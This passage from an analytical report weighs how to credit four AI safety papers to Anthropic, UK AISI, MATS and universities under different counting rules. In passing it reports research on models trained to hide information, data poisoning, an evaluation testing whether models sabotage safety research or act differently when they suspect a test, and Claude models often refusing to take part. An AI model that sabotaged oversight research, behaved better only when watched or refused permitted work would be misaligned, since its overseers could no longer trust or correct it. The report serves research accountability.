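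Anthropic's share is 2/5 if fellows count as outside researchers. It rises to 4/5 if a program counts "Anthropic Fellows Program" as Anthropic and ignores the universities, or to 3/5 if it splits each fellow between the fellowship and the university. Sleight's fifth isn't clearly independent of Anthropic, since Constellation runs part of the fellowship for the lab, and Hägele and colleagues don't explain what he did.

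Crediting the corresponding authors doesn't settle the matter either. The first page lists two, Alexander Hägele at EPFL and Jascha Sohl-Dickstein at Anthropic, so each institution would get half the credit.

*The Hot Mess of AI* thanks eight people for discussions, including Kit Fraser-Taliente, who had listed Anthropic as an affiliation on *Activation Oracles* a month earlier. The acknowledgements don't mention Anthropic beside the name, and they misspell it as "Frasier-Taliente", so a program matching names against a staff list might miss it. This hardly matters here, because the paper has two Anthropic authors. On a paper with none, an acknowledgement like this could be the only sign that someone from a lab had helped.

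Hägele and colleagues don't say in the main text or acknowledgements who paid for their computing or how much they paid, though it was very probably the fellowship. The project needed a lot of computing, because the team collected at least 30 answers to most questions and 320 to each question in one experiment.

### A MATS newcomer with two advisers

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, found that a language model trained to answer questions about activations can reveal information that another model was trained to hide. Activations are the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text.

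The first author, Adam Karvonen, lists MATS and Truthful AI, the non-profit that Owain Evans runs. His contact email is a personal one, so using email addresses to settle unclear affiliations wouldn't work here. Four of the 11 authors list Anthropic, which gives the lab 4/11 (0.36) of the credit. If Karvonen is split between his two affiliations, Truthful AI gets 2.5/11 (0.23) and MATS gets 1.5/11 (0.14). The other three authors are from EPFL, ENS Paris-Saclay and Northeastern University.

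Anthropic therefore has more authors on the paper than any other organisation, although outsiders mostly wrote it. It would count as an Anthropic paper if credit went to the organisation with the most authors, but as a MATS or Truthful AI paper if credit went to the first author's organisation.

The last two authors, Evans of Truthful AI and Samuel Marks of Anthropic, advised the project equally, and the team randomised their order, according to a note on the first page. Marks came last. Randomising is fair to two equal advisers, but an analyst who credits the last author's institution would give Anthropic the whole paper, and would have given it to Truthful AI if the draw had gone the other way.

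Karvonen and colleagues trained oracles for four models. Anyone can download three of the models, which come from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families. The lab's role is much harder to replace for the fourth, Claude Haiku 3.5, because Anthropic's ordinary customers receive Claude's answers but not its activations. Somebody at Anthropic had to run that part of the work or give the other researchers access.

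Without Claude, the paper would have lost a check that the method also works on a commercial model, but it would have kept its main comparisons. In those, the team tested its oracles against older methods on two sets of models from the open families. Another team had trained one set to keep secrets, and Karvonen and colleagues trained the other to give harmful advice. Training the oracle took 10 processor-hours for the Qwen model and 90 for the largest Llama, which is a tiny part of a MATS fellow's computing budget.

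Marks's advice may have mattered more than access or money, but the first page doesn't show who proposed what. The basic idea, training a model to answer questions about activations, came from another team in 2024. Karvonen and colleagues trained on more varied data and tried the method on harder problems, which either adviser or Karvonen himself could have suggested.

### An outside evaluation that needed the lab's permission

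The last of the four papers has no lab author. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, found no instance of four leading models sabotaging simulated safety research, although two of them, both Claude models, often refused to take part.

All five authors are listed under the institute's name, with no individual affiliations. Three of them, Souly, Kirk and Davies, also worked on the poisoning paper, where Davies listed Oxford as well. The missing affiliations don't affect Anthropic's share, which is 0/5. But a program that searched only for institutions under authors' names might fail to assign the report to any institution.

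Three of the models were commercially available: Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5. The fourth was an unreleased version of Claude Opus 4.5. The team could read the full chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, for the Claude models but not for GPT-5. They used it to check whether a model suspected it was being tested, which could lead it to behave better than usual.

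Anthropic's help affected which questions the team asked, as well as which models it could test. The team based some of its scenarios on how Sonnet 4.5 and an earlier version of the unreleased model had behaved.

The researchers didn't need permission for much of the rest. They wanted their tests to look like real use of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, so they intercepted the requests it sends to Anthropic and worked out its tools from those. They compared the results with records of their own institute's use of Claude Code. They built the tests on Petri, a free tool that came out of the Anthropic Fellows Program. As with an open model, Anthropic can't take it back.

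One comparison used the finished Opus 4.5 in place of the early version because of "availability issues". The team saw very similar results from the two versions on other measures, so an outsider could eventually have tested something very similar without asking Anthropic. Anthropic's permission therefore mostly gave the institute an earlier start and a view of the model's reasoning. Both are valuable in a safety test, since a warning is much more useful before release.

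In the executive summary, Souly, Kirk and colleagues describe the access but not its terms, such as whether Anthropic saw a draft or could ask for changes. To judge how independent the report is, readers need those terms more than the list of authors.

### The four papers under four rules

Each score in the table is Anthropic's. "Not disclosed" means the paper's main text and acknowledgements don't settle the point. If an entry refers to a first page or a summary, the point may appear elsewhere in the paper.

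| | Souly, Rando and colleagues | Hägele and colleagues | Karvonen and colleagues | Souly, Kirk and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First author's post | UK AISI | Anthropic fellow, EPFL | MATS, Truthful AI | UK AISI |
| Who proposed the idea | Grew out of experiments by Chapman (Turing Institute) and Davies (UK AISI, Oxford) | Not disclosed; the underlying theory is Sohl-Dickstein's (Anthropic) | Not on the first page; extends another team's 2024 method | Not in the summary; the institute developed the methods |
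| Funding | UK public money and computing; computers for the main experiments not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not on the first page | Not in the summary; UK AISI is a government body |
| Access | Open models and OpenAI's paid service; main models trained from scratch | Paid services and open models | Open models, plus activations from Claude Haiku 3.5 | Models on sale, an unreleased Claude, and Claude's full reasoning |
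| First-author counting | 0 | 0, or 1 if the fellowship counts as the lab | 0 | 0 |
| Fractional counting | 2.5/13 = 0.19 | 2/5 = 0.40, or 4/5 = 0.80 | 4/11 = 0.36 | 0/5 = 0 |
| Primary organisation | 0 (UK AISI) | 0 or 1 | 0 (MATS or Truthful AI) | 0 (UK AISI) |
| Any lab tie | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If fellows count as outside researchers, Anthropic gets credit for none of the four papers under first-author counting and all four under the any-tie rule. Under fractional counting, it gets 0.19 + 0.40 + 0.36 + 0 = 0.95 papers, or about 24% of the total. That share rises to about 34% if the fellowship counts as part of the lab. Searching the affiliations for Anthropic's name would find every paper except the UK AISI report.

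The rules give the most consistent results for the UK AISI report, where only the any-tie rule gives Anthropic any credit. They also fairly consistently give Anthropic a minor part in the poisoning paper, but that result needs qualification because, according to the contribution statement, a lab researcher ran the main experiments. An analyst who read the statement would probably still name UK AISI as the primary organisation, because its staff led both the project and the writing, but might record the lab researcher's role separately.

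*The Hot Mess of AI* is the only one of the four papers credited to a different side under first-author counting, and the change depends on how a fellowship is classified. An analyst could reasonably name Anthropic as the primary organisation, because its staff supervised the project and one of them had proposed the theory, or EPFL, because Hägele came from there and did much of the work.

*Activation Oracles* changes category for a different reason. Anthropic lists it on the Alignment Science Blog with a summary that begins "We train language models". The blog also lists *The Hot Mess of AI*, but not the poisoning paper or the UK AISI report. Under the website test that Delaney and colleagues used, a paper counts fully for a company that posts it, so the blog entry would move *Activation Oracles* from 0 to 1, even though seven of its 11 authors work elsewhere. Anthropic also directs people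 to the blog for a full list of its fellows' projects, but the index doesn't mark which papers those are. Readers could easily take Karvonen for an Anthropic fellow when he came through MATS.

The scores are also a poor guide to how much each paper depended on the lab. *The Hot Mess of AI* has the highest share of lab authors, but its experiments used models that anyone could rent or download. The UK AISI report has the lowest share, but nobody could have tested Opus 4.5 before its release without Anthropic's consent. Hägele and Gema might never have taken up their question without Sohl-Dickstein, so their paper probably depended on Anthropic as well, but only through his interests, which he would have taken with him if he had moved to a university.

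Three of the papers also share a small pool of lab mentors. Carlini advised on the poisoning paper, Ethan Perez is an author of *The Hot Mess of AI*, and Marks advised on *Activation Oracles*. All three mentor Anthropic's fellows and newcomers in MATS's Anthropic stream. Counting by first author assigns the three papers to a government institute, a Swiss university and a mentorship scheme, which hides how close together their lab advisers work.

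### What fuller disclosure does to a paper's label

None of the four papers relied on free computing credits alone, but *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) comes close. In its acknowledgements, the authors thank OpenAI for GPT-4o credits "that enabled our experiments". They also list public funders in Belgium, the European Union, the United States and Britain, and an Apple fellowship that supported one author.

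"Enabled" is a strong word, though the authors are in the best position to know whether it is accurate. GPT-4o was commercially available, and a group with that many grants could perhaps have bought what it needed. The note doesn't give the value of the credits. OpenAI's contribution was small if they were worth $1,000, but the experiments might not have happened without them if they were worth $50,000.

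The authors also thank Gretchen Krueger for discussions that "helped shape this project" and Naomi Bashkansky for help getting access to computing, but they don't state where either person worked. Help shaping a project can matter more than a gift of credits, so a careful checker would need to look up both people's jobs at the time, using the kind of outside records that Bak-Coleman and colleagues relied on.

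This acknowledgement is much more informative than the one in *The Hot Mess of AI*, where a lab almost certainly paid for more. A program that searched only acknowledgements would mark *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* as tied to OpenAI but find no lab named in those of *The Hot Mess of AI*. Disclosing a small gift can therefore make a paper look less independent than one that discloses nothing. Analysts can reduce this problem by recording the size and kind of each tie and treating a missing funding statement as unknown rather than zero.

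### Following a person instead of a paper

Some of what goes into a paper happens before the project starts. Alex Cloud is the lead author of the 2025 study of subliminal learning, which Anthropic counts among its fellows' work. Alex Turner, who mentors the MATS group Team Shard, writes on its web page that Cloud joined as a newcomer in the summer of 2024. By the start of the next MATS programme, Cloud was mentoring others alongside Turner, and he later got a job at Anthropic.

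Turner doesn't say when Cloud started the job, so his account doesn't show whether Cloud was an outsider when he did the work on subliminal learning or when the paper appeared in July 2025. A first-author count could assign the paper to a fellowship or to Anthropic, depending on which affiliation Cloud listed and when. The page is still useful because it records a stage of his training that a count of the paper's affiliations would probably miss.

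Jacob Goldman-Wetzler, from the same 2024 group as Cloud, also accepted an offer from Anthropic, and Turner writes that several others have gone on to the Anthropic Fellows Program. Goldman-Wetzler also co-wrote the 14-author study of models that do worse when given longer to think, which Hägele and Gema led before *The Hot Mess of AI*.

Turner's page recruits applicants to his group, so he has a reason to mention the people who did well. Some of them might have reached Anthropic without MATS. But if the training helped, a program funded largely by philanthropists contributed to research that now counts as a lab's. All four rules leave out that contribution because they cover only a finished paper and the people and gifts directly connected with it. Crediting every teacher an author ever had would be absurd, and no obvious line separates a summer with Turner from a good undergraduate course.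 For a funder deciding whether to support MATS, though, Cloud's later papers are part of what the money bought, whichever institution he lists on them.
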